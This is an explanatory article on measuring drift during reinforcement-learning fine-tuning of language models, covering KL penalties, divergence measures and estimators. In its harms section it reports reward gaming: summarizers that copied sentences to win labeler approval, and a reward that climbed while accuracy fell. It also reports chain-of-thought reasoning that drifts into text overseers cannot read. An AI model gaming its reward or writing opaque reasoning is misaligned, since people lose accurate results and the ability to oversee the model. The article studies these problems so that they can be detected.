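# Detecting out-of-distribution drift during reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

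## How reinforcement learning can move a language model outside familiar text

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. The pieces, called tokens, are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's parameters until it gives high probability to the token that really comes next in a very large collection of documents. To write with the finished model, a program samples one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product:

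$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before position $t$. The model predicts the next token using only the prefix, which consists of $x$ and $y_{<t}$.

A pretrained model continues documents, which is not the same as answering questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B produced the right name, then continued with a gambling-law deadline and facts about the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences. Developers call this further training post-training, and reinforcement learning is one part of it. Unlike the other common methods, reinforcement learning trains the model on text the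 model itself writes. That text changes as the model changes, and the reward alone does not keep it close to the documents used in pretraining.

### One step of training

A run usually starts with two copies of the same model. Training changes one copy, called the policy, while the other, called the reference model, stays frozen as a record of the starting point.

In each step, the training program takes a batch of prompts and samples one or more responses, called rollouts, to each from the policy. A reward function scores each rollout, and an optimizer adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in high-reward rollouts more probable and those in low-reward rollouts less probable. The next step samples from the updated policy. If a prompt asks for 17 × 24 and two of four rollouts reach the correct answer, 408, the simplest version of the update raises the probability of every token in those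 two rollouts, including any odd phrasing before the answer.

The two main families differ in the source of the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and a second network, the reward model, is trained to predict which response they prefer. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had labelers pick the best of four continuations and fitted their reward model to the choices. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running unit tests on code. Lambert dates the term RLVR to the work on Tülu 3 in the fall of 2024. A reward model only approximates human preferences and can be badly wrong about unusual text. It is much harder for the policy to get a wrong answer past an answer checker,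 but the check typically doesn't cover the text leading up to the answer.

The most widely used algorithms for the update are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO clips the objective, so moving a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its value at sampling time brings no further gain. It also commonly trains a critic, a network that estimates how much reward to expect from a given prefix. GRPO keeps the clipping but drops the critic. Instead, it samples several responses to the same prompt and measures how far each reward is above or below the group's average. Clipping restrains how much the model changes in each step, but over thousands of steps the model can still move far from the reference model.

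### How changed outputs become changed inputs

Even if the training prompts stay the same throughout training, the prefixes change because each token the model samples becomes part of the prefix for its next prediction. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) describes the prefix as the state and the next token as the action, with training changing which states the model will visit. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, call the effect recursive because changing one token changes every later prefix in that response.

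Small changes in token probabilities add up over a long response. If the policy has a 1 percent chance at each position of picking a token that the reference model would not have picked, the chance that a 500-token response contains no such token is $0.99^{500}$, which is less than 1 percent. After the first such token, the policy is continuing a text that the reference model would not have produced on that occasion.

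*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after RLVR by running both versions over the same responses to competition mathematics problems. The two versions gave nearly identical next-token probabilities at more than 98 percent of positions under a conservative training recipe, and at more than 83 percent under a looser one. The team then let the original model write the solutions, but took the next token from the conservatively trained version wherever the two disagreed strongly. Substituting about 38 tokens per response, under 4 percent of the text, raised accuracy from roughly 8 to 25 percent. Inserting about 29 of the original model's tokens into the trained model's responses, in place of its own, lowered accuracy back to 8 percent, although most of those tokens looked reasonable to a reader.

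This is good evidence that small edits redirect whole responses, but weaker evidence that they produce unfamiliar text. At positions where the trained and original models differed strongly, the trained model's most likely token was among the original model's top three more than 80 percent of the time under either recipe. Much of the change was sharpening, meaning that training concentrated probability on responses the model could already produce.

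Researchers had already found the same feedback loop in imitation learning. A program that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver has few examples of a car drifting toward the verge. Its first mistake puts it in a situation that the recordings do not cover, where it is more likely to make another. This mismatch between training inputs and later inputs is called covariate shift. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show that a learner that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the expert's situations can, in the worst case, make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, that is ten mistakes, whereas independent errors would give an average of 0.1. In their remedy, DAgger, the learner acts, the expert says what to do in the situations the learner reaches,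 and the learner trains on those examples too. The number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to $T$, provided that the expert could recover from a slip within a few steps. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) notes that text generation has the same problem, known there as exposure bias.

The parallel is useful but inexact, because reinforcement learning already trains the policy on prefixes it generated itself and gives it feedback on the resulting text. The mismatch arises in the components that stay fixed while the policy changes. A reward model fitted to the starting model's text has to score a new kind of text, which is why Ziegler and colleagues collected fresh human labels during some of their runs. The reference model has to assign probabilities to prefixes that it would rarely have generated.

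### Three kinds of drift

"Drift" can mean at least three different things here, and a detector for one may miss the others.

Output drift is a change in the probabilities the policy assigns to responses, relative to the reference model. For example, after the words "Let me", the reference model might assign "check" a probability of 0.05 and the policy 0.40.

Prefix drift occurs when the policy's own prefixes move into text that the reference model would rarely have encountered or generated. For example, a policy might learn to open each solution by restating the problem as computer code. Two hundred tokens later, it is predicting from a context that the reference model would almost never have produced, even if the two models would make the same next-token predictions from that point on.

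Representation drift is a change in a network's activations for a given text. Activations are the vectors of numbers that the network computes internally on the way to its prediction. Given the same encyclopedia paragraph, the original and fine-tuned models might predict the same next word from noticeably different activations. The text needs to be held fixed, since activations recorded on fresh rollouts differ from earlier ones partly because the network has changed and partly because the text has.

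A model's behavior and its internal activations can drift differently during fine-tuning. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, tracked four models through fine-tuning on mathematics and code. Under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, some behaviors, such as the tendency to agree with the user, moved away from their starting values and then partly returned, while the activations kept moving further from theirs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changed behavior much less, with an average shift across alignment measures of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for supervised fine-tuning.

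### The boundary that nobody can observe

Text is out of distribution for a language model when the internal features the model learned in pretraining do not reliably carry the right information about it. Text does not have to appear in the pretraining documents to be in distribution, since almost every paragraph a person writes is new and models handle most of them well.

No direct test shows whether a text is unfamiliar to a model, so researchers use proxies. They may check whether the reference model gives the text a reasonable probability, whether the activations resemble those for ordinary text, or whether the model still reaches known answers when it continues from the text. These checks can disagree. For example, a correct proof in unusual notation would have a low probability, but the model might still continue from it without trouble.

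The distributions that define the problem cannot be known exactly. Nie points out that the distribution of prefixes a policy visits can only be approximated from samples. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define drift as divergence from the distribution of human language, which they treat as fixed but unknown because nobody can compute it. They are also unsure whether mixing English and Chinese counts as drift, since bilingual people do the same. Every detector is therefore a proxy, and its value depends on whether it predicts something that people care about.

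### The harms a detector might predict

The first candidate is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on one task damages performance on others. In a small experiment by Nie with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, deliberately harsh supervised fine-tuning on school mathematics lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 43.6 to 36.4 percent. A light reinforcement-learning run on the same task left the score at 44.2 percent. Reinforcement learning is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for forgetting.

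Reward over-optimization means that the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized model does improve on the measure, but the measure is wrong. This can look like success, as it did with the summarization models that Ziegler and colleagues trained on 60,000 human comparisons. The models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labelers preferred the result to human-written summaries 96 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 84 percent on news articles. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Over-optimization also occurs in RLVR. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of small-budget runs, mentions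 a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model's text unreadable. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and people who oversee these models read it to find out what the model is doing. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early RLVR model, switched between English and Chinese in its reasoning. An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 found fragments such as "Ear illusions." Sullivan and Koller prove that rewarding only the final answer sets no upper limit on drift away from human language, because a policy can change its reasoning arbitrarily without losing any reward. The theorem covers what training permits and does not predict how far a given run will drift.

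These harms can occur separately. A policy can write an illegible chain of thought and still get the right answer. Sullivan and Koller cite an experiment in which removing the illegible passages made performance considerably worse. A signal that warns of forgetting well may therefore be useless for detecting illegible reasoning.

### The penalized objective

The standard defense is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference model:

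$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second is the reverse KL divergence, the average log-ratio of policy to reference probability over text sampled from the policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty.

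The idea was used in sequence generation before large language models existed. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016; conference version 2017) wanted to improve networks that composed melodies and proposed drug-like molecules. Their rewards, such as rules of music theory, captured only part of what makes a good melody, and plain reinforcement learning would have overwritten what the network had learned from real music. They therefore kept a frozen copy of the pretrained network and penalized the trained network for diverging from it. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to the 774-million-parameter language model GPT-2. They wrote that the penalty keeps some randomness in the policy, holds it near text on which the reward model is valid, and preserves coherence and topic, which their labelers were not asked to judge. Because runs with the same $\beta$ ended up at quite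 different distances from the original model, they sometimes adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a target KL divergence, such as 10 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for positive-sounding text.

The penalty is softer than it may sound. The policy that maximizes the objective exactly has the form

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

For news summaries, Ziegler and colleagues set the penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 0.1 and scaled rewards to a standard deviation of 1 on the starting model's text. At the optimum for these settings, if one response's reward is one standard deviation higher than another's, its odds against the other are $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times what they were in the starting model. Training stops well short of this optimum in practice, but the penalty still allows a very rare response to become common.

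Lambert reports in *Regularization* that most RLHF implementations still used such a penalty as of 2026. Some RLVR recipes omit it, including DAPO, the looser of the two recipes in the Qwen experiments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes token-level implementations, which estimate the penalty by subtracting the reference model's log-probability from the policy's at each sampled token. A run with the penalty therefore also produces an estimate of the policy's divergence from the reference model, which helps explain why this estimate became the usual measure of drift.

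## What the divergence from the reference model measures

The KL divergence in the training penalty compares two probability distributions over whole responses to the same prompt. The comparison can run in either direction:

$$\text{Reverse:}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

$$\text{Forward:}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

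Reverse and forward KL are both zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. Reverse KL weights each response by how often the policy writes it, and forward KL by how often the reference model does. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses the names this way, but *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses "forward" for KL(π‖π_ref), which is reverse KL here. It is therefore worth checking the formula before comparing two published figures.

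*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) interprets reverse KL in terms of working out which of the two models wrote a response. When the policy wrote it, reverse KL is the expected evidence for the policy, measured in log-odds. For example, a divergence of 2.08 nats (ln 8) means that responses from the policy multiply the odds in the policy's favor by a geometric mean of 8.

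Practitioners often call KL divergence a "distance", but Lambert points out that it is not a true one. Swapping the two models changes the value, and two distributions that each have a small divergence from a third need not have a small divergence between them. Cohen and colleagues prove the second point with an example similar to this one. Suppose human authors never write a certain phrase, while the reference model and the policy both write it in one response in a thousand. The policy's divergence from the reference model is then zero and the humans' divergence from the reference model is 0.001 nats, yet the policy's divergence from the humans is infinite. A low divergence from the reference model therefore does not guarantee that the policy is close to human writing.

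### From whole responses to single tokens

Nobody can sum over all possible responses, but the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so the log-ratio is a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the prefix at position $t$, which consists of $x$ and $y_{<t}$. Now average both sides over responses from the policy. The term at position $t$ depends only on the prefix and on the token that comes next, so whatever the policy writes afterwards drops out. For a fixed prefix, averaging over the next token gives the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. Averaging over prefixes then gives the chain rule:

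$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The divergence for a whole response is the expected sum of the token-level divergences along the prefixes that the policy visits. Positions after the response ends add nothing.

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, stress that the chain rule always draws prefixes from the first of the two distributions, which for forward KL is the reference model. A training program that uses the policy's rollouts and swaps the two distributions in the KL formula at each token gets a usable number, but not the forward KL between responses.

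*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a frozen model's outputs by adding vectors to its activations. The paper splits the effect of a change at one position exactly into two parts, the change in the divergence at that position and the change in the expected divergence at all later positions.

The chain rule shows why prefix drift can add little to the divergence. Suppose the reference model opens one response in a thousand by restating the problem as computer code, while the policy opens every solution that way, and the two models agree on everything else. The opening adds ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, to the divergence. Every later term in the sum is zero, because each one compares only how the two models continue the same prefix, not how likely the reference model was to produce that prefix. Averaged over 500 tokens, the 6.9 nats come to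 0.014 nats per token, which is easy to overlook.

Cohen and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained a model to play a teacher under a fixed KL budget for each conversation. The policy used most of the budget in the first few turns to switch to empty replies, and continuing to give empty replies added very little KL. They advise practitioners to think about total KL rather than KL per token.

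### Lost responses and new responses

Suppose the reference model solves a type of problem by contradiction in 1 percent of its responses, and training reduces the policy's rate to one in a billion. If the other responses keep their relative frequencies, reverse KL is 0.01 nats. Reverse KL is an average over the policy's responses, so the missing proofs contribute almost nothing to it. The 0.01 nats comes almost entirely from the other responses, each of which is now about 1 percent more frequent. Forward KL is 0.15 nats, and it would go to infinity if the policy's probability for these proofs fell to zero, while reverse KL would stay at 0.01.

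Swapping the two models swaps the forward and reverse KL. If 1 percent of a policy's responses are of a kind that the reference model would produce once in a billion responses, the reverse KL is 0.15 nats and the forward KL is 0.01 nats.

If a policy stops producing a set of responses with total reference probability $p$ and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, its reverse KL is $-\log(1-p)$. When $p$ is one half, that is only 0.69 nats. Reverse KL therefore rises as diversity is lost, but it stays small until the loss is severe. It is also the same whether the dropped responses were all worthless or included every correct answer.

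Reverse and forward KL differ noticeably only when the change is large. If the probability of "check" after "Let me" rises from 0.05 to 0.06 while the alternatives shrink in proportion, reverse KL at that token is 0.00099 nats and forward KL is 0.00094. If the probability rises to 0.40 instead, reverse KL is 0.56 and forward KL is 0.33. Zucchet and Linderman show that both directions have the same shape near the point where two models agree. Entesari and colleagues give its form for a single token as half the variance, under the reference model, of the changes in the scores the network uses to compute its probabilities. Because variance depends on squared changes, doubling a small change quadruples the divergence, so the first changes in a run hardly show.

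Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", where a mode is a cluster of probable responses. These terms describe the result of fitting one distribution to another by minimizing the divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the contrast appears when the fitted distribution is too simple to match its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A sufficiently flexible model can match both peaks by minimizing either divergence.

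They also show that in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the surviving modes depend mainly on the penalty coefficient $\beta$ and on how the rewards compare with the reference probabilities. If all correct answers receive equal rewards, the exact optimum preserves their relative frequencies from the reference model for any $\beta$, so a correct answer that was 15 times as common as another remains so. The direction of the KL penalty can still matter in practice. In a mathematics test with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results with a reverse penalty than with a forward one, and suggests that the forward penalty kept the policy's choices more varied than the task required.

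### Surprisal minus entropy

Reverse KL mixes two quantities, and only one of them concerns unfamiliar text. Splitting the log-ratio into its two logarithms and averaging each over the policy's responses gives:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{average reference surprisal}}\;-\;\underbrace{H(\pi)}_{\text{policy entropy}}$$

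Reference surprisal is the negative log-probability that the reference model gives to a text, so it is high for text the reference model would rarely write. Entropy is the average negative log-probability that the policy gives to its own responses, and it is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the same identity for the training objective, where a KL penalty is equivalent to a bonus for entropy plus a bonus for text with high reference probability.

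The divergence can therefore rise because the policy writes text that is less likely under the reference model or because it writes less varied text. These two causes can be badly confused, as a small example shows. For some prompt, the reference model splits nearly all its probability evenly among eight good answers.

Policy A always gives the same one of the eight answers. Its reverse KL is ln 8, or 2.08 nats. Its average reference surprisal is also 2.08 nats, the same as before training, because the reference model assigns all eight answers equal probability.

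Policy B behaves like the reference model 90 percent of the time. In the remaining 10 percent it writes a string to which the reference model gives a probability of $10^{-9}$. Its divergence is:

$$0.9\ln 0.9+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{10^{-9}}\approx 1.75\ \text{nats}$$

Its average reference surprisal is:

$$0.9\ln 8+0.1\ln 10^{9}\approx 3.94\ \text{nats}$$

The policy that produces a bizarre string in a tenth of its responses has the lower divergence, so an alarm set at 2 nats would flag the harmless specialist and miss this policy.

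Adding and subtracting the reference model's own entropy shows where each reading comes from:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\big(\text{average surprisal}-H(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)+\big(H(\pi_{\text{ref}})-H(\pi)\big)$$

The first bracket is excess surprisal, the amount by which the average surprisal of the policy's responses exceeds that of the reference model's own responses. The second is lost entropy. For policy A the sum is 0 + 2.079. For policy B it is 1.864 − 0.117, where the second term is negative because the occasional strange string makes the policy slightly more varied than the reference model. Sharpening alone, as in policy A, can raise the divergence without any movement into unfamiliar text.

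Excess surprisal is closer to an out-of-distribution score than KL is, because it depends on the policy only through the text the policy writes. The subtraction matters for real responses because no fixed threshold on raw surprisal could work across lengths and topics. If the reference model's surprisal averages half a nat per token, an ordinary 500-token response has a surprisal of 250 nats and a probability of about $10^{-109}$, far lower than that of the alien string in the example.

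The entropy in these formulas is that of whole responses, which for a language model is a sum over tokens. Training logs often record a different quantity. *Probe with Participation Trophies*, for instance, tracks an average of token entropies and notes that this differs from both the response-level sum and the entropy of the final answers. Subtracting a per-token average from a whole-response surprisal would give a meaningless figure. The paper also warns against treating low entropy as a sign of correctness, since low entropy shows only that the model's continuations are predictable to the model itself.

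### How other divergences treat rare outputs

Reverse KL penalizes each of the policy's responses according to the logarithm of $t=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Other divergences apply different functions to the same ratio, and the penalties differ most for text that the reference model would almost never write.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. It equals the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of responses, so it never exceeds 1. Jensen-Shannon divergence, in its usual form, compares each model with a fifty-fifty mixture of the two and averages the two resulting KL divergences. The mixture gives every response at least half the probability that either model gives it, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Chi-squared divergence is the average over the policy's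 responses of $t$, the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, minus 1. It has no upper limit.

The table below gives the results for the two policies from the example. The last column shows the case where policy B's string is far less probable and its behavior is otherwise unchanged.

| Measure | Policy A: one good answer | Policy B: string at $10^{-9}$ | Policy B: string at $10^{-90}$ |
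|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (nats) | 2.08 | 1.75 | 20.4 |
| Forward KL (nats) | infinite | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Average reference surprisal (nats) | 2.08 | 3.94 | 22.6 |
| Total variation | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Jensen-Shannon (nats) | 0.50 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Chi-squared | 7 | $10^{7}$ | $10^{88}$ |

Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence measure how often a policy departs from the reference model but not how far. This is a serious weakness for detecting text that is very unlike the reference model's, and a worse one when the divergence is used as a training penalty. Cohen and colleagues prove that when training is constrained by a limit on total variation, the optimal policy raises the probability only of actions with the highest expected reward, however unlikely those actions were under the original model. If the KL divergence is finite, anything impossible under the reference model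 stays impossible. This guarantee means little for language models, because their final layer gives every token at least a tiny probability. In practice, a KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's.

Total variation's insensitivity to rare tokens is useful for deciding which tokens to leave out of an update. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* describes DPPO, a 2026 training method that compares the policy being updated with the slightly older version that sampled the rollouts. Small numerical discrepancies make the probability ratios between the two very large on low-probability tokens, while total variation stays stable.

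By contrast, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that when a policy learns from a fixed set of human preferences between the reference model's responses, a KL penalty is too weak to keep it to responses those data cover well. Their theory measures coverage by the average of $t$ over the policy's responses, which is 8 for policy A and about ten million for policy B. Since an average of logarithms cannot exceed the logarithm of the average, KL is never more than the log of this coverage number. A small chi-squared divergence therefore guarantees a small KL, but not the reverse, so Huang and colleagues base their training method on chi-squared.

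Chi-squared is the measure most sensitive to rare text, but it is also the hardest to estimate from samples, which makes it awkward to use as a monitor. Suppose policy B writes its string, which again has probability $10^{-9}$ under the reference model, in only one response in 10,000. Reverse KL falls to 0.001 nats, while chi-squared is still about 10, higher than for policy A. But a batch of 1,000 rollouts has a 90 percent chance of not containing the string, and an estimate from such a batch would show no sign of it.

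### How much is a nat?

Suppose someone samples from the reference model repeatedly and keeps the first response that passes some test. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) gives the resulting divergence as the negative logarithm of the probability of passing. The formula holds because filtering multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor. A divergence of one nat corresponds to a test that 37 percent of responses pass, and ten nats to a test that one response in 22,000 passes.

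Best-of-$n$ sampling gives a second yardstick, closer to what reinforcement learning does. A program draws $n$ responses from the reference model, scores them and returns the one with the highest reward. To find the divergence, replace each response by its rank $u$, the fraction of the reference model's responses that score lower. For a single draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$, which is also the ratio between the two distributions, so:

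$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

By this formula, picking the best of 4 responses gives a divergence of 0.64 nats, the best of 16 gives 1.84 and the best of 1,000 gives 5.9. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 10 nats for positive-sounding text corresponds to the best of roughly 60,000. A small divergence can accompany a large improvement in the measured reward. For example, the best of 4 outscores a fresh response from the reference model up to 80 percent of the time. The comparison doesn't show how efficiently a training algorithm uses KL, and Lambert notes that algorithms such as PPO typically use much more of it than best-of-$n$ sampling does.

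*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. The derivation above treats rank as continuous, which assumes that the $n$ draws are all different. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most return the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The eight-answer example has a similar limit. If the reward ranks one of the eight above the rest, the best of 64 samples is almost always that answer, which reproduces policy A at 2.08 nats, whereas the formula gives 3.17.

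The formula is a good approximation for long responses, which rarely repeat word for word. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For best-of-16 sampling and a $\delta$ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. The formula overstates the divergence mainly for short answers and for prompts on which the reference model gives nearly the same response every time.

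## Estimating the divergence from sampled text

Computing the exact KL divergence between two language models requires summing over every possible response. A Qwen model chooses among roughly 150,000 tokens at each position, which gives about $10^{2588}$ possible responses of 500 tokens. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the computation is hard even for nondeterministic finite-state automata, which are far simpler models of text than neural networks. Every KL figure in a training log is therefore an estimate from a sample of rollouts, and some common ways of computing it give very inaccurate results.

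### From token log-probabilities to a number

Lambert describes estimating reverse KL by sampling a response to each prompt from the policy, then running both the policy and the reference model once over the finished text. Each model's pass gives the log-probability of every token in the response. The reference model's log-probability is subtracted from the policy's at each token, and the differences are summed over the response. The estimate is the average of these sums over responses and prompts.

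Suppose the policy's log-probabilities for a three-token response are −0.2, −1.1 and −0.1, and the reference model's are −0.5, −0.9 and −0.1. The differences are 0.3, −0.2 and 0, so the response contributes 0.1 nats. The middle difference is negative because the reference model gave that token a higher probability than the policy did. The total for a response can also be negative, even though the true divergence is always at least zero.

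### Three formulas for one token

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared this subtraction with two alternatives, and training libraries have since adopted all three. Each needs only the ratio $r=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ at the sampled token:

$$k_1=-\log r,\qquad k_2=\tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2,\qquad k_3=r-1-\log r$$

The k1 estimator subtracts the reference model's log-probability of the sampled text from the fine-tuned model's. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples equals the true divergence. But individual estimates are often negative, and when the two models are close, the average is small compared with the positive and negative estimates that cancel to produce it.

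k2 squares the logarithm, so it is never negative on any token. Its average is half the sum of the variance of k1 and the squared divergence. This is close to the divergence only when the models nearly agree, so k2 is biased.

Schulman formed k3 by adding $r-1$ to k1. Over the policy's own samples, $r$ averages exactly 1, because weighting $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ by $\pi$ and summing gives the reference model's total probability. Adding $r-1$ therefore leaves the average unchanged, and when $r$ is near 1 it cancels most of the fluctuation in $-\log r$. Statisticians call such a term a control variate. k3 is never negative, because $\log r$ never exceeds $r-1$.

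A vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, is enough to show how the formulas behave. The reference model gives each token a probability of 0.5. The table lists the average estimate from a single token, plus or minus its standard deviation, for three policies that favor A increasingly strongly.

| | Policy 0.55/0.45 | Policy 0.9/0.1 | Policy 0.99/0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True KL (nats) | 0.0050 | 0.368 | 0.637 |
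| k1 | 0.0050 ± 0.10 | 0.368 ± 0.66 | 0.637 ± 0.46 |
| k2 | 0.0050 ± 0.0005 | 0.285 ± 0.34 | 0.307 ± 0.74 |
| k3 | 0.0050 ± 0.0007 | 0.368 ± 0.67 | 0.637 ± 4.5 |

When the policy's probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, k1 needs about 40,000 independent tokens to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the divergence, while k3 needs two. At 0.9 and 0.1, k3 no longer has an advantage, and both estimators need more than 300 tokens.

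At 0.99/0.01, k3 is much worse than k1. Its value is 0.19 for token A and 45 for token B, because the reference model gives B 50 times the policy's probability. A sample of 50 tokens has a 60 percent chance of containing no B, in which case the k3 estimate is 0.19, less than a third of the true value. On the same sample, k1 gives 0.68, which is only slightly too high. This makes k3 awkward for monitoring drift, since it is most precise when little has changed and tends to underestimate the divergence when the policy rarely produces something that the reference model produces often.

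Schulman's own test used normal distributions instead of tokens and gave similar results. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the divergence for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. When the true divergence was 0.5, the ratios were 2 for k1, 1.73 for k2 and 1.7 for k3. In that second case k2 overestimated the divergence by 25 percent, but for the policy at 0.9/0.1 it underestimates the divergence by 23 percent, so no fixed correction can remove its bias.

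The policy and the reference model usually agree closely at most positions, which suits k3 when it is applied to each token and the results are summed. Applying it once to the probability ratio of a whole response is far riskier, as Amini and colleagues found with a GPT-2 model they had trained to write positive film reviews. They sampled 4,000 continuations for each of 512 short prompts. With one response per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while the whole-response version of k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute the low average to numerical instability. The large spread came from responses, often negative reviews, that were rare from the trained model but much more likely from the original. Choosing the best multiplier for the $r-1$ term, instead of 1, corrected the low average and the large spread but made the estimate no steadier than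 k1.

### Using the whole vocabulary

All three formulas use only the probabilities of the sampled token, but the pass over the text has already produced both models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Amini and colleagues use all of these to compute the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position, then sum along the response as before. In the two-token example, this gives the true divergence from a single position, with no noise, for any policy.

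In a longer response, the estimate still depends on which prefixes are sampled, but it remains unbiased by the chain rule. It is never negative, because each term is a KL divergence. Its variance is never higher than that of k1, because replacing a random quantity with its average, given the preceding tokens, cannot add variance. This replacement is called Rao-Blackwellization.

In the film-review test, the Rao-Blackwellized estimate had a standard deviation of 0.11 nats, against 0.16 for k1. k1 would need about twice as many responses to match it. Amini and colleagues also used the Rao-Blackwellized estimator to compute the training penalty. Over five runs with each estimator, rewards and divergences varied widely under k1 but were consistent under the Rao-Blackwellized estimator. They then trained 18 models with each estimator, at different penalty strengths. Of the models that no other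 model beat on both reward and divergence, 76 percent used the Rao-Blackwellized estimator, as did 95 percent of those with a divergence below 5 nats. The evidence comes from one small model and one easy task, but the variance result is a theorem and does not depend on either.

Using the full distributions adds little computation, since the models calculate them anyway, so the main obstacle is memory. Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* gives a figure of about 150 million log-probabilities for one 1,000-token response with a Qwen model, which is 600 megabytes per model at four bytes each. A program that only measures the divergence can avoid most of this memory use by processing a few positions at a time and keeping one number for each. Computing a gradient requires keeping much more.

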